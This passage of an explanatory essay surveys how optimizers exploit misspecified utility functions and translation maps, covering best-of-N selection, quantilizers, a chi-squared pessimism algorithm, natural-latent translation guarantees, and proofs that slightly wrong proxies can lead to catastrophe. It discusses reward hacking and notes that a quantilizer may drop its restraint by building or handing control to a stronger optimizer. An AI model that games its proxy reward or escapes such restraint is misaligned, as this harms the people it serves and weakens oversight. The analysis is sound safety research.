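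Their second quantity is coverage, which measures how well the reference distribution μ represents the states we hope to find. For a comparator with distribution π*, it is the average of the density ratio π*(y)/μ(y) over samples from π*, and lower values mean better coverage. If the comparator samples from the best sixteenth of supplies in the same proportions as normal operation, its coverage C is 16.

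By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any selection rule is at most √(C ε²), where C is now that rule's own average density ratio and ε² is the mean squared error before selection. Best-of-N has an average ratio of at most N, so its average error is at most √(N ε²). This limit grows only as the square root of N, but it isn't always tighter than the earlier one. If the map is wrong by 0.01 at every state, the earlier inequality limits the average error of best-of-100 to 1, and the new one limits it to 0.1. For the water-supply map with a thousand candidates, the earlier limit is 0.001 and the new one is 0.03, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large errors.

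Theorem 3.1 of the paper combines this with the chance of missing good states. For utilities between 0 and 1, and once N is larger than some multiple of C log(1/ε), the regret relative to the comparator is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's choice. The second is the regret caused by selecting on errors. Balancing the two gives a best N proportional to (C log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then at most proportional to (C ε² log(1/ε))^(1/3). The table below gives rough values for C = 16, leaving out constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the best guarantee any method can offer in general, on the same rough scale.

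| Root-mean-square error ε | Best N | Regret bound for best-of-N | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 217 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 1,008 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | 4,678 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |

Making the map ten times as precise justifies increasing the number of candidate states searched by a factor of less than five, and the bound improves by that same factor. Searching ten times as many states would be too many.

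Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N does lose about √(N ε²), so the second term is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose a tester measures ε = 0.01. That could be an error of 0.1 on one state in 100 or an error of 1 on one state in 10,000, since both have a mean square of 10⁻⁴. If the affected states have the highest scores, best-of-100 picks one about 63 percent of the time in the first case, and best-of-10,000 does the same in the second. A larger N can therefore select rarer and more serious errors even when ε is the same.

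The paper also proves that for every N there is some problem with low coverage on which best-of-N loses at least about ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01, ten times ε itself. N has to be large enough to find good states and small enough to avoid misread ones, and sometimes no value is both. When a suitable N exists, finding it requires knowing ε for the specific situation, but a test usually gives only an average over many situations. The paper also notes that it may be impossible to know where harm begins for a particular prompt.

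An exception occurs when the comparator's largest density ratio is small, not just its average. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. The largest ratio is small when good states are all about equally good and reasonably common, as when a response is simply right or wrong and the model often gets it right. In the paper's experiments, described in a later section, tuned best-of-N was often about as good as the paper's more elaborate method. But the guarantee is weak when the largest ratio is much bigger than the average, and it can be exponentially bigger.

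### The limit for any algorithm

The last column of the table is based on a lower bound on regret that holds for every algorithm that chooses among sampled states. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any such algorithm and any attainable coverage C of at least 16, there is a true reward, a score with mean squared error at most ε², and a comparator with coverage at most C such that the algorithm's regret is at least ¼√(C ε²).

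In the proof, the score is zero everywhere, so it gives the algorithm no information. Whatever distribution the algorithm produces, one can choose a true reward that is slightly higher wherever the comparator puts more probability than the algorithm does. The difference is small enough on average to stay within the limit on squared error. More computation can't help, because the score would be the same if the true reward were different. However, the result is for the worst-case true reward, and a particular map may have less harmful errors. For example, with a few hundred candidates, the water-supply map's regret is far below the bound in the table.

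Rearranging the formula shows that guaranteeing a regret of at most r against a comparator with coverage C requires a root-mean-square error of at most 4r/√C. For r = 0.01 and C = 16, the error must be at most 0.01. If the states worth finding have a probability of only one in 10,000 under the reference distribution, C is 10,000 and the error must be at most 0.0004. So the further users want the optimizer to go beyond normal operation, the more precise the map must be.

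### A penalty on the density ratio

Huang and colleagues also describe an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It aims for the distribution π that maximizes

(expected score under π) − β · χ²(π, μ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which in their definition is half the amount by which the average density ratio of π exceeds 1. The penalty therefore acts on the same quantity that governs the error in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and β sets its weight. The solution gives each state a density ratio of (score − λ)/β if its score is above a threshold λ, and zero otherwise, where λ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

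To sample from this distribution, the algorithm first draws N candidates and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its target density ratio, scaled so that a state with the maximum possible score is always accepted. It returns the first candidate it accepts, or one further random draw if it accepts none.

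For the water supply with β = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.855, and the misread state has a density ratio of (1 − 0.855)/0.01, or about 14.5. The algorithm picks that state about once in 70,000 choices, whether there are a thousand candidates or a million. It would certainly accept the misread state if it drew it, but it usually stops after about fifteen draws. The supplies it chooses have an average utility of 0.885, compared with 0.85 in normal operation and 0.9 for the best supply. With β = 0.001, the average rises to 0.895, but the algorithm picks the misread state about once in 9,000 choices.

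A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio of 14.5 would average slightly more (0.8965), as Taylor's optimality result implies, so it is the better choice in this example. The advantage of the chi-squared version is that its average density ratio is only about 3, compared with 14.5 for the quantilizer. If we know only that ε = 0.001, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the error is 0.0017 for the chi-squared version and 0.0038 for the quantilizer.

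Many training methods for language models instead penalize Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the density ratio grow exponentially with the score rather than linearly. Suppose we set the strength of this penalty so that the ordinary supplies the system chooses again average 0.885. The misread state then has a density ratio of about 5,100, and the system picks it about 0.5 percent of the time, about 350 times as often as under the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Kullback–Leibler regularization can fail to reach the optimal guarantee no matter how strong the penalty is.

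For any fixed β, and once N is large enough to sample accurately, the regret of the pessimistic algorithm is at most a constant times

√(C ε²) + βC + ε²/β.

N doesn't appear in this expression, so adding candidates can't weaken the guarantee. It only helps the algorithm sample more accurately from a distribution that β fixes. Setting β to ε/√C reduces the expression to a multiple of √(C ε²), which matches the limit for any algorithm. This takes on the order of √C/ε candidates, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 4,000 for C = 16 and ε = 0.001. A further theorem shows that no method can do this with far fewer than 1/ε candidates.

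The designer still needs to know the map's precision, because the right value of β depends on ε and C. If β is too small, the third term grows without limit, just as √(N ε²) did. But a bigger computer no longer makes the system more dangerous by default.

### Whether expected utility is the right yardstick

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that for most language tasks nobody observes a true numerical reward, and people only say which of two responses they prefer. Sriraman and Block therefore judge an algorithm by its win rate, which is how often its response beats one from the reference distribution, and judge the score by how often it misorders a random pair. On these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen but deteriorates when N is too large. They propose a variant that avoids this deterioration,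 and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than this variant.

When outcomes are certain, a translation map's value errors add no regret if they leave the order of states unchanged. Engineers who only want the best of several certain outcomes should therefore measure how often the map puts two states in the wrong order.

Win rate is a poor measure, though, for a utility function that has to keep a town from being poisoned, because a poisonous water supply and a slightly cloudy one each count as one lost comparison against a clean one. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a utility function can misorder few pairs and still lose a lot of expected reward. An agent that weighs risks also needs to know how large the differences in utility are, because it has to decide whether a small improvement is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Expected utility is meant for such decisions,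 so the results of Huang and colleagues are the relevant ones.

### Whether restraint can replace precision

These results suggest that a practical approach is to accept an imprecise map and restrain the optimizer. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. To keep the expected error under 0.01, a 0.01-quantilizer needs an average error below one in 10,000, while best-of-a-million needs an average error below one in 100 million. In the water example, restraint loses almost no value, since the 0.01-quantilizer's ordinary choices average 0.8995 and perfect selection would get 0.9. A later section covers the related proof that an agent's limited capability can make even a poor proxy useful.

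Restraint gives up little value here because good water is common in normal operation. Suppose instead that engineers want a treatment that yields a supply worth 0.95, which normal operation produces one time in a billion. Best-of-N needs about three billion candidates for a 95 percent chance of drawing such a supply. By then it will have drawn the misread state some 3,000 times, and the misread state scores higher. Keeping the expected error under 0.01 in a search that large would require an average error of about three in a trillion. If the new treatment never occurs in normal operation, a quantilizer won't choose it at any q. Restraint reduces the precision required for small improvements on what already happens, but people often want an optimizer so they can find something new.

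Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward. In all three tasks, reinforcement learners trained on the scores got high scores but did badly on the real goals, and the quantilizers did better on those goals. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In these tests, it was easier to avoid the harm from a bad score than to also get some benefit from the score.

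The reference distribution can also contain bad states that the map ranks incorrectly. If one in a thousand normal water supplies is tainted and the map ranks it among the very best, a 0.01-quantilizer delivers tainted water 10 percent of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer always does. Bad states that the map ranks correctly do no harm, because they fall outside the top fraction. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, because the average harm is then already large before the quantilizer multiplies it.

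So far the optimizer has drawn its candidates from the distribution on which engineers tested the map. In practice, they may come from a planner that proposes unusual combinations of settings. The density ratio is then how much more likely the planner makes a state than normal operation does, multiplied by how much more likely selection makes it. If the planner proposes the misread state once in a thousand tries instead of once in a million, best-of-1,000 picks it 63 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent when the candidates are states from normal operation. Engineers who rely on restraining the optimizer therefore have to test the map on the planner's proposals.

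Repeated choices also multiply the ratio, and MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. Suppose that three treatments on successive days would dissolve lead from the pipes. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen on its day, the sequence has a one in a trillion chance of starting on any given day. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh every day may raise each probability to one in 100, which makes the sequence a million times more likely. If the harms from separate days only add up, the factor stays at 100. To keep it at 100 for harmful combinations too, the system would have to rank whole sequences and pick from the top 1 percent, which is much harder to compute.

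Operators may be tempted to keep loosening the restraint set by q. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that appears to improve performance, while adding risk, until a possibly sudden failure. The water table shows the same pattern for N, with harm that is hard to notice up to 10,000 candidates and overwhelming at a million. An operator who loosened the restraint a little whenever things went well would see no sign of the danger in the score.

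*Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its restraint when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that handing control to a maximizer would usually be a bizarre action under the reference distribution, so a quantilizer would seldom do it. By the density-ratio inequality, a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to do it as an agent that samples directly from the reference distribution. This bound is reassuring if the distribution describes people who run a waterworks by hand, but much less so if it describes engineers who regularly build and deploy stronger optimizers.

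## Translation guarantees measured in bits

The bounds so far assume that an ideal map exists. Wentworth and Lorell prove that for a certain kind of concept, a faithful translation must exist, however different the new model's internals are. Their theorem allows for small errors, measured in bits of uncertainty. Further arithmetic is needed to work out what a given number of bits means for an agent that maximizes a utility function.

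### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Their models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may differ elsewhere. Each agent explains these observations with latent variables, and Bob's may be very different from Alice's. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent, A, is a function of Bob's latent, B. If Alice has the old model and Bob has the new one, this function is a translation map for one concept.

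A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two long series of rolls of the same biased die. The rolls in X₁ help predict those in X₂, but only by revealing the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. The theorem assumes that Bob's latent mediates, meaning that it fully explains the correlation between X₁ and X₂.

A latent is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, because one can measure it in any part of the container and it accounts for nearly everything that distant parts have in common.

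If Alice's latent A is redundant, Bob's latent B determines it. Once B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any X₁ that is still possible can occur with any X₂ that is still possible. Alice must read the same value of A off both, so all the possible values of X₁ and X₂ must give the same A, which therefore depends only on B. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares B to a pipe that carries all the information between X₁ and X₂, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

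Redundancy is also necessary if Alice knows only that Bob's latent mediates. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each accounts for everything it shares with the other. Alice's latent A must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone to be a function of Bob's latent B in both cases. This is why Wentworth and Lorell call the natural latent conditions the most general ones that guarantee translation. They also have to assume that Alice's latent mediates. A reader of their forum version noted that her latent could otherwise be a constant, which is a function of anything but carries no information. A concept that fails the conditions may still translate into a particular model, but Alice would have to look inside that model to find out.

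### The coin example

In practice the conditions hold only approximately. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the number of bits needed, on average, to specify A to someone who knows B. It is 0 if B determines A, and 1 if A is a fair coin toss about which B carries no information. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(A|X₁) and H(A|X₂), and the mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows B. The approximate theorem is

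H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Either X₁ or X₂ can supply all but at most ε_red bits of the information about A that B lacks. Information that both can supply is shared between them, and given B they share at most ε_med bits. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives the same kind of argument in a few lines of algebra.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin's bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The median is nearly redundant because one batch's median can usually be predicted from the other batch, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12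 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A normal approximation gives an actual error of about 0.041 bits.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up 6 percent of the range and contribute about 93 percent of the uncertainty. If the coin is exactly fair, heads and tails are about equally likely to be the median, and the uncertainty is about a full bit. If heads has a probability of 0.6, tails outnumber heads in a batch less than once in ten billion tries. The average therefore describes a coin drawn at random well, but understates the uncertainty for a coin that someone has chosen for being close to fair. An agent that treats water only as much as the legal limit requires makes that kind of choice.

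### What a missed disaster costs

Suppose that Alice's latent records whether the water is poisonous, which has probability p, and that Bob's latent carries no information about it. The remaining uncertainty is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Probability of the disaster | Bits lost by missing it completely |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

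A translation that meets a guarantee of 0.12 bits, as in the coin example, can therefore carry no information about a disaster that happens 1.6 percent of the time. Ruling this out for the one-in-a-million supply would require a guarantee tighter than 0.00002 bits.

A discrepancy that is large in bits can also be harmless. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two observers who each see many rolls of the same die. Pooling their rolls halves the variance of either observer's estimate of the bias, which is worth half a bit no matter how many rolls they see. The two estimates may differ only in the sixth decimal place, yet by this measure the discrepancy is more than 20,000 times as large as overlooking the poisonous supply.

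When two translations miss the same disaster, the one with less uncertainty can be more dangerous. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 0.001. If Bob's latent carries no information about it, the uncertainty is 0.0114 bits. An agent that selects on Bob's latent alone can't favour the disaster, but still encounters it one time in a thousand. Now suppose every disaster occurs at a single value b of Bob's latent, b has a probability of 0.0025, and 40 percent of the supplies at b are poisonous. The uncertainty is only 0.0024 bits, but a map that translates each value of B into the most likely value of A will translate b as safe. An agent that likes b for some other reason will then choose it every time and poison the town 40 percent of the time.

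### From bits to regret

A bound on average uncertainty also limits how often a translation is wrong. If the most likely value of A has probability m given Bob's latent, the uncertainty in bits is at least log₂(1/m), which is at least 1 − m. A map that always picks the most likely value therefore has an error probability no greater than the average uncertainty in bits. For latents with discrete values, then, low entropy does imply a function that is right with high probability, a question left open in a footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. By the density-ratio inequality, the map is wrong at most 100 times as often under a 0.01-quantilizer as under its base distribution, so using this bound to keep the error rate to 0.01 requires a guarantee of 0.0001 bits.

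The theorem is therefore still useful for finding out what a new model represents and for reading those representations on ordinary inputs, where an occasional mistake does little harm. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this use with the example of a biased die. If a set of activations mediates between two sets of rolls, it must encode the bias. With a tight enough bound, the theorem can also support a restrained optimizer.

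If the optimizer is unrestrained, the uncertainty about A must be at most ε at every value of B that it can bring about. With utilities between 0 and 1, the value error at each of these values is then at most ε, and by the earlier argument the regret is at most 2ε. Alternatively, the map can carry over probabilities instead of a single best guess, as de Blanc's maps may do. The value b would then count as a 40 percent chance of poisoning and get a low utility.

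Both remedies require that the probabilities stay the same when the agent acts. In normal operation, clear water with ordinary chlorine readings is nearly always safe. But an agent that aims for these signs may produce them with a new treatment that dissolves lead from the pipes. The theorem covers only what the agents expect to observe, whereas de Blanc's prediction matching at least compared the two models under every action. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests measuring the agreement between two agents by what they predict under interventions.

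A weaker condition is easier to test. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution...* treats the world as a mixture of several distributions and proves that the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the errors in its parts. If the mixture's error is ε, a part with weight α can have an error as large as ε/α. If contaminated supplies have a weight of one in a million, even ε = 0.00002 allows an error of 20 bits, which does not constrain a yes-or-no variable at all. The post's next question is what follows if the latent stays natural when the weights change.

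For a value transfer, measuring uncertainty in bits is informative when the test gives contaminated and uncontaminated supplies equal weight. A latent that carries no information about contamination then leaves a full bit of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 0.01 bits, the map misses at most 2 percent of the contaminated supplies. When one supply in a million is contaminated, at most two in 100 million are contaminated and missed, so choosing the best of a million supplies picks a missed one at most 2 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the original water-supply map. But testers can give extra weight only to disasters they have thought of.

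### Noise and disagreement

These conditions are hard to meet precisely. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of a random bit and a copy that has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a fresh random bit. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative function of one is certain to match a function of the other, so an exact natural latent no longer exists. For pairs of normally distributed observations that are almost perfectly correlated, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* finds that no latent can have both a mediation error and a redundancy error below about a fifth of a bit.

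That floor applies to a single latent that must meet both conditions. A transfer requires only that the old latent be redundant and the new one mediate. In the coin example, the median does not mediate and the bias is not fully redundant, yet the translation still works for most coins.

The definition of redundancy used here also requires the observations to determine the latent's value. A looser definition allows the latent to be partly random, provided that once either observation is known, the other adds no information about it. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presents a computer-checked proof that if a latent nearly meets the looser conditions, some latent nearly meets the strict ones. The total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, a bound that contributors later cut to 96. With a factor of 96, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.00002 bits requires a starting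 error of about 0.0000002 bits.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is a bigger obstacle, since people usually replace a model because the new one predicts better. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's. Their natural latents satisfy the conditions to within roughly a billionth of a bit, but one contains a million bits about the channel and the other contains none. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem and mention a version of the theory based on algorithmic information that avoids it.

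A more general theory of concepts has the same difficulty with rare events. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* compares with natural latents, covers concepts arranged in a hierarchy and includes the natural latent result as a special case. Its approximate guarantees are also bounds on conditional entropy, and a rare disaster adds just as little to that entropy.

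### Whether redundancy protects rare cases

The best defense of natural latents is that real disasters leave many traces, whereas the arithmetic above treats a disaster as a single hidden fact. Poisonous water shows up in laboratory samples, dead fish and hospital admissions. Suppose ten such signs each independently fail to appear in one contaminated supply out of ten. All ten then fail in only one out of ten billion, and best-of-a-million would pick such a supply at most once in 10,000 choices. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most things people have words for can be grounded in natural latents, usually several at a time, so many of the things people value might have this kind of protection.

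The redundancy condition does not establish that contamination is visible in many places when it occurs, or that the new model's latent still accounts for those signs in such cases. Both would have to be shown separately. If contamination is rare enough, the redundancy error stays tiny even when contamination leaves no trace anywhere, because predicting its absence is nearly always right. The bound also does not improve as the number of signs grows, since the proof uses only two observables and having more only lets Alice choose the pair with the smallest errors. Some concepts do not have many visible signs at all. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's forum version pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. A poison that takes twenty years to cause illness would be an example.

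The signs must also fail independently under optimization. If one treatment in a million hides contamination from all ten signs at once, this common failure is 10,000 times more likely than ten independent failures, and most of the protection is lost. An optimizer that scores supplies by their signs will favour such treatments. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues more generally that different systems may reliably arrive at the same concepts, but that this convergence may be fragile when the "optimization regime" changes. If so, agreement on ordinary data is weak evidence about the states an optimizer would seek out. To keep the expected loss from such failures under 0.01 in best-of-a-million selection, engineers would have to show that all ten signs miss contamination in fewer than one in 100 million of the supplies the planner proposes.

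## Proofs that small misspecification can permit catastrophe

The water-supply map is wrong about one state in a million, and an unlimited optimizer that relies on it will poison the town. Two papers study how general this problem is. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that a function can pass a strict test of agreement with the intended utility and still lead an optimizer to the worst possible state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about people's preferences a proxy must carry to be safe. Neither paper discusses translation maps, but a translated utility is a proxy, so their theorems apply to it wherever their assumptions hold.

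### Optimizers and catastrophic proxies

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent, test whether its utility function g is close enough to the intended utility f, and deploy the agent if it passes. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes g, a starting distribution over states and a number k representing optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and the probability that g exceeds any given level below its maximum approaches 1.

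One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the state's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a poisonous supply has a starting probability of one in a million and a score of 1, and all other supplies score 0.9. The optimizer produces the poisonous supply about 2 percent of the time at k = 100 and 99.8 percent of the time at k = 200.

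A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if the expected intended utility ends up no higher than η as k grows without limit, for every optimizer and starting distribution. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest value that f can take. Under this strict definition, a proxy that gives its top score to both a good state and a terrible one isn't catastrophic, because some optimizers would settle on the good state.

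### Worlds with finitely many states

In the simplest setting, the world has n possible states, where n is finite, and utilities run from 0 for the worst imaginable state to 1 for the best. A proxy passes the test if it disagrees with f on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose f is not constant and is below 1 in every state. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/n.

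In the proof, if β is below that threshold, the test allows no disagreements and only f itself can pass. Otherwise, a copy of f that changes the score of f's worst state to 1 also passes, and every optimizer of that copy will end up in that state.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

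| Switches | Intended utility | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct in three of the four states, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so β would have to be below about one in a million to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

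Perfect states make catastrophe harder. Scores cannot exceed 1, so an overrated state can at most tie with a correctly scored perfect state. A catastrophic proxy must therefore underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one. If f takes at least three different values, such a proxy exists exactly when β is at least (m + 1) divided by the number of states, where m is the number of perfect states. With 100 perfect supplies among a million, the test would have to permit 101 errors. However, a proxy with a single error can still do harm, even if it doesn't meet the strict definition of catastrophic. If a poisonous supply ties with the 100 perfect ones and all were equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimizer ends up poisoning the town about 1 percent of the time.

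### Thin spikes in a continuous world

The second setting replaces the list of states with a cube, [0, 1]ⁿ, whose n coordinates describe the world. Utility functions must be continuous and take both the values 0 and 1. Testers draw states from a distribution with a probability density, and a proxy passes if the probability that it differs from f by more than a tolerance α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f and every α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

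They build it from f in three steps.

- Choose a small λ, no more than α/2, and cut f off at λ from below and at 1 − λ from above. This changes no score by more than α, and it leaves every truly good state with a score below 1.
- At a state b where f is 0, add a cone-shaped spike that rises to 1. It is now the only state with the top score.
- At some other state a, add a spike that goes down to 0, so that the proxy covers the full range from 0 to 1 as the definition requires.

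The proxy differs from f by more than α only inside the spikes, which can be thin enough that their total probability is below β. As k grows, every optimizer concentrates on b, where f is 0.

For example, let the world be a line from 0 to 1 with f(x) = x, and set α = 0.02, β = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The upward spike can be centered at 0 and the downward one at 0.5, each with a radius of 0.0003. Together they cover 0.09 percent of the line, and the proxy's average error is only about 0.0004. The upward spike's slope of about 3,300 looks contrived, but in ten dimensions a spike with a radius of 0.4 would pass the same test and need a slope of only about 2.5.

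Testing the worst state directly does not help much. If testers check only b, they rule out a proxy that peaks exactly at b, but a proxy can still have its spike right next to b.

A translation map can produce such a spike even if the old utility function is smooth. This happens if the map sends the worst supply to the best old state, and sends the supplies closest to it to old states along a path from that best state to their correct translations. Such a map can still be accurate on average because it mistranslates few states, but a map that is accurate everywhere can't produce the spike, because the earlier limit on its value error, Lδ, also limits the height of any spike.

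The informal account *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* accepts that limiting the error at every state rules out the worst proxies, but argues that guaranteeing such a limit is infeasible, because a tiny local change in a function can greatly change its largest error. The objection is fair when a map is tested on samples and nothing else is known about it. It is weaker when engineers choose the map from a restricted family, such as linear maps, because the theorem allows any continuous function as the proxy.

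### Wrong trade-offs between the right attributes

The third setting comes closer to how people usually describe values. The intended utility depends on a list of attributes, such as purity and cheapness for a water supply, and increases strictly with each of them. A *tradeoff proxy* increases strictly with the same attributes but may weigh them differently. Only some combinations of attributes are feasible, and the Pareto frontier consists of those in which one can't raise any attribute without lowering another.

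If the feasible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has an intended utility of η or less. The proxy's highest score always lies on the frontier, because anywhere else one could improve some attribute without worsening the others. To prove the converse, Cross and colleagues construct, for any point on the frontier, an increasing function that reaches its highest feasible value only at that point.

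Suppose purity and cheapness each run from 0 to 1, cannot add up to more than 1, and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the utility function. The best supply is entirely pure and has a utility of 0.9. The worst supply on the frontier, where purity and cheapness add up to 1, is the cheapest one, with no purity and a utility of 0.1. Now suppose a translation map ranks every supply correctly by purity but shrinks each difference in purity to a tenth of its true size. The translated utility then gives purity an effective weight of 0.09 and cheapness a weight of 0.1, so the agent delivers the cheapest supply, even though the map's purity readings correlate perfectly with the correct ones. For a utility function that makes trade-offs, the map therefore has to get the scale right, which a test of correlation cannot check.

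The frontier limits the damage, though. A supply that is neither pure nor cheap has a utility of 0, and no tradeoff proxy will choose it. Total catastrophe requires a feasible point that neither beats nor loses to any other point on every attribute, allowing for ties. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. At the other extreme, if all attributes can reach their maximum together, the frontier is a single point and every tradeoff proxy chooses it.

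A map that loses an attribute is worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that increase with each attribute they include. They proved that if optimization of such a proxy converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because resources spent on those attributes would raise the proxy more elsewhere. They also gave a condition under which the true utility must eventually fall. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this second result holds only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, and that the condition excludes all utility functions with a lower limit, including any that run from 0 to 1.

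In Neth's own example, true utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Optimizing the proxy ends with a true utility of about 4.25. People who started with 3 of each attribute, a total of 6, end up worse off, while those who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, end up slightly better off.

### Whether such proxies are likely

Cross and colleagues state that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They call their spike construction unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The spike has to be at one of the worst states, and nothing in ordinary fitting favors putting it there.

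The railway junction example supports this view. If one of the four states, chosen at random, gets a random score between 0 and 1, the agent still picks the best state 75 percent of the time and crashes the trains only 2.5 percent of the time.

But random errors become much more dangerous when there are many states. Ten such junctions have about a million joint settings. Suppose a setting is worth 0 if trains crash anywhere, and otherwise the average over the junctions, so that the best is worth 0.9. Trains crash somewhere in 94 percent of the settings. If one setting in 1,000 gets a random score, about 1,000 settings are misread, and some of them almost certainly score above 0.9. The agent then picks a misread setting, which is as likely to cause a crash as any other. Even if only one setting in 100,000 is misread, the agent causes a crash about 61 percent of the time. It ends up in a bad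 state because most states are bad, even though the errors don't favour bad states.

This calculation assumes that errors are large and independent. If every error were small, the number of settings would not matter. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends on how the errors of real maps and scores are distributed, which later sections discuss.

A theorist might instead try to estimate the likelihood by assuming that training favours simple functions, those that short programs can compute. According to a follow-up post, *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, this assumption alone does not determine the likelihood, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. For example, one can design a universal language in which every program outputs a particular catastrophic proxy unless it begins with ten zeros. A program whose bits are chosen by coin flips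 then outputs that proxy more than 99.9 percent of the time. A similar language would favour a safe proxy just as strongly. A reader commenting on the post doubts that simplicity is the right assumption for learned functions, since they may be about as complex as the massive data used to train them.

At least one natural error leads to the worst result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between a waiting state with a reward of 0, a means state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.001, the best policy earns about 0.1 per step on average.

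Suppose the proxy gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1. An agent that stays at the means forever then scores 5 per step, while one that keeps returning to the goal scores about 0.1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices makes this kind of error if people choose means for what they lead to. A translation map could make a similar error if a means and its end nearly always occur together in the data, as chlorine and safe water do.

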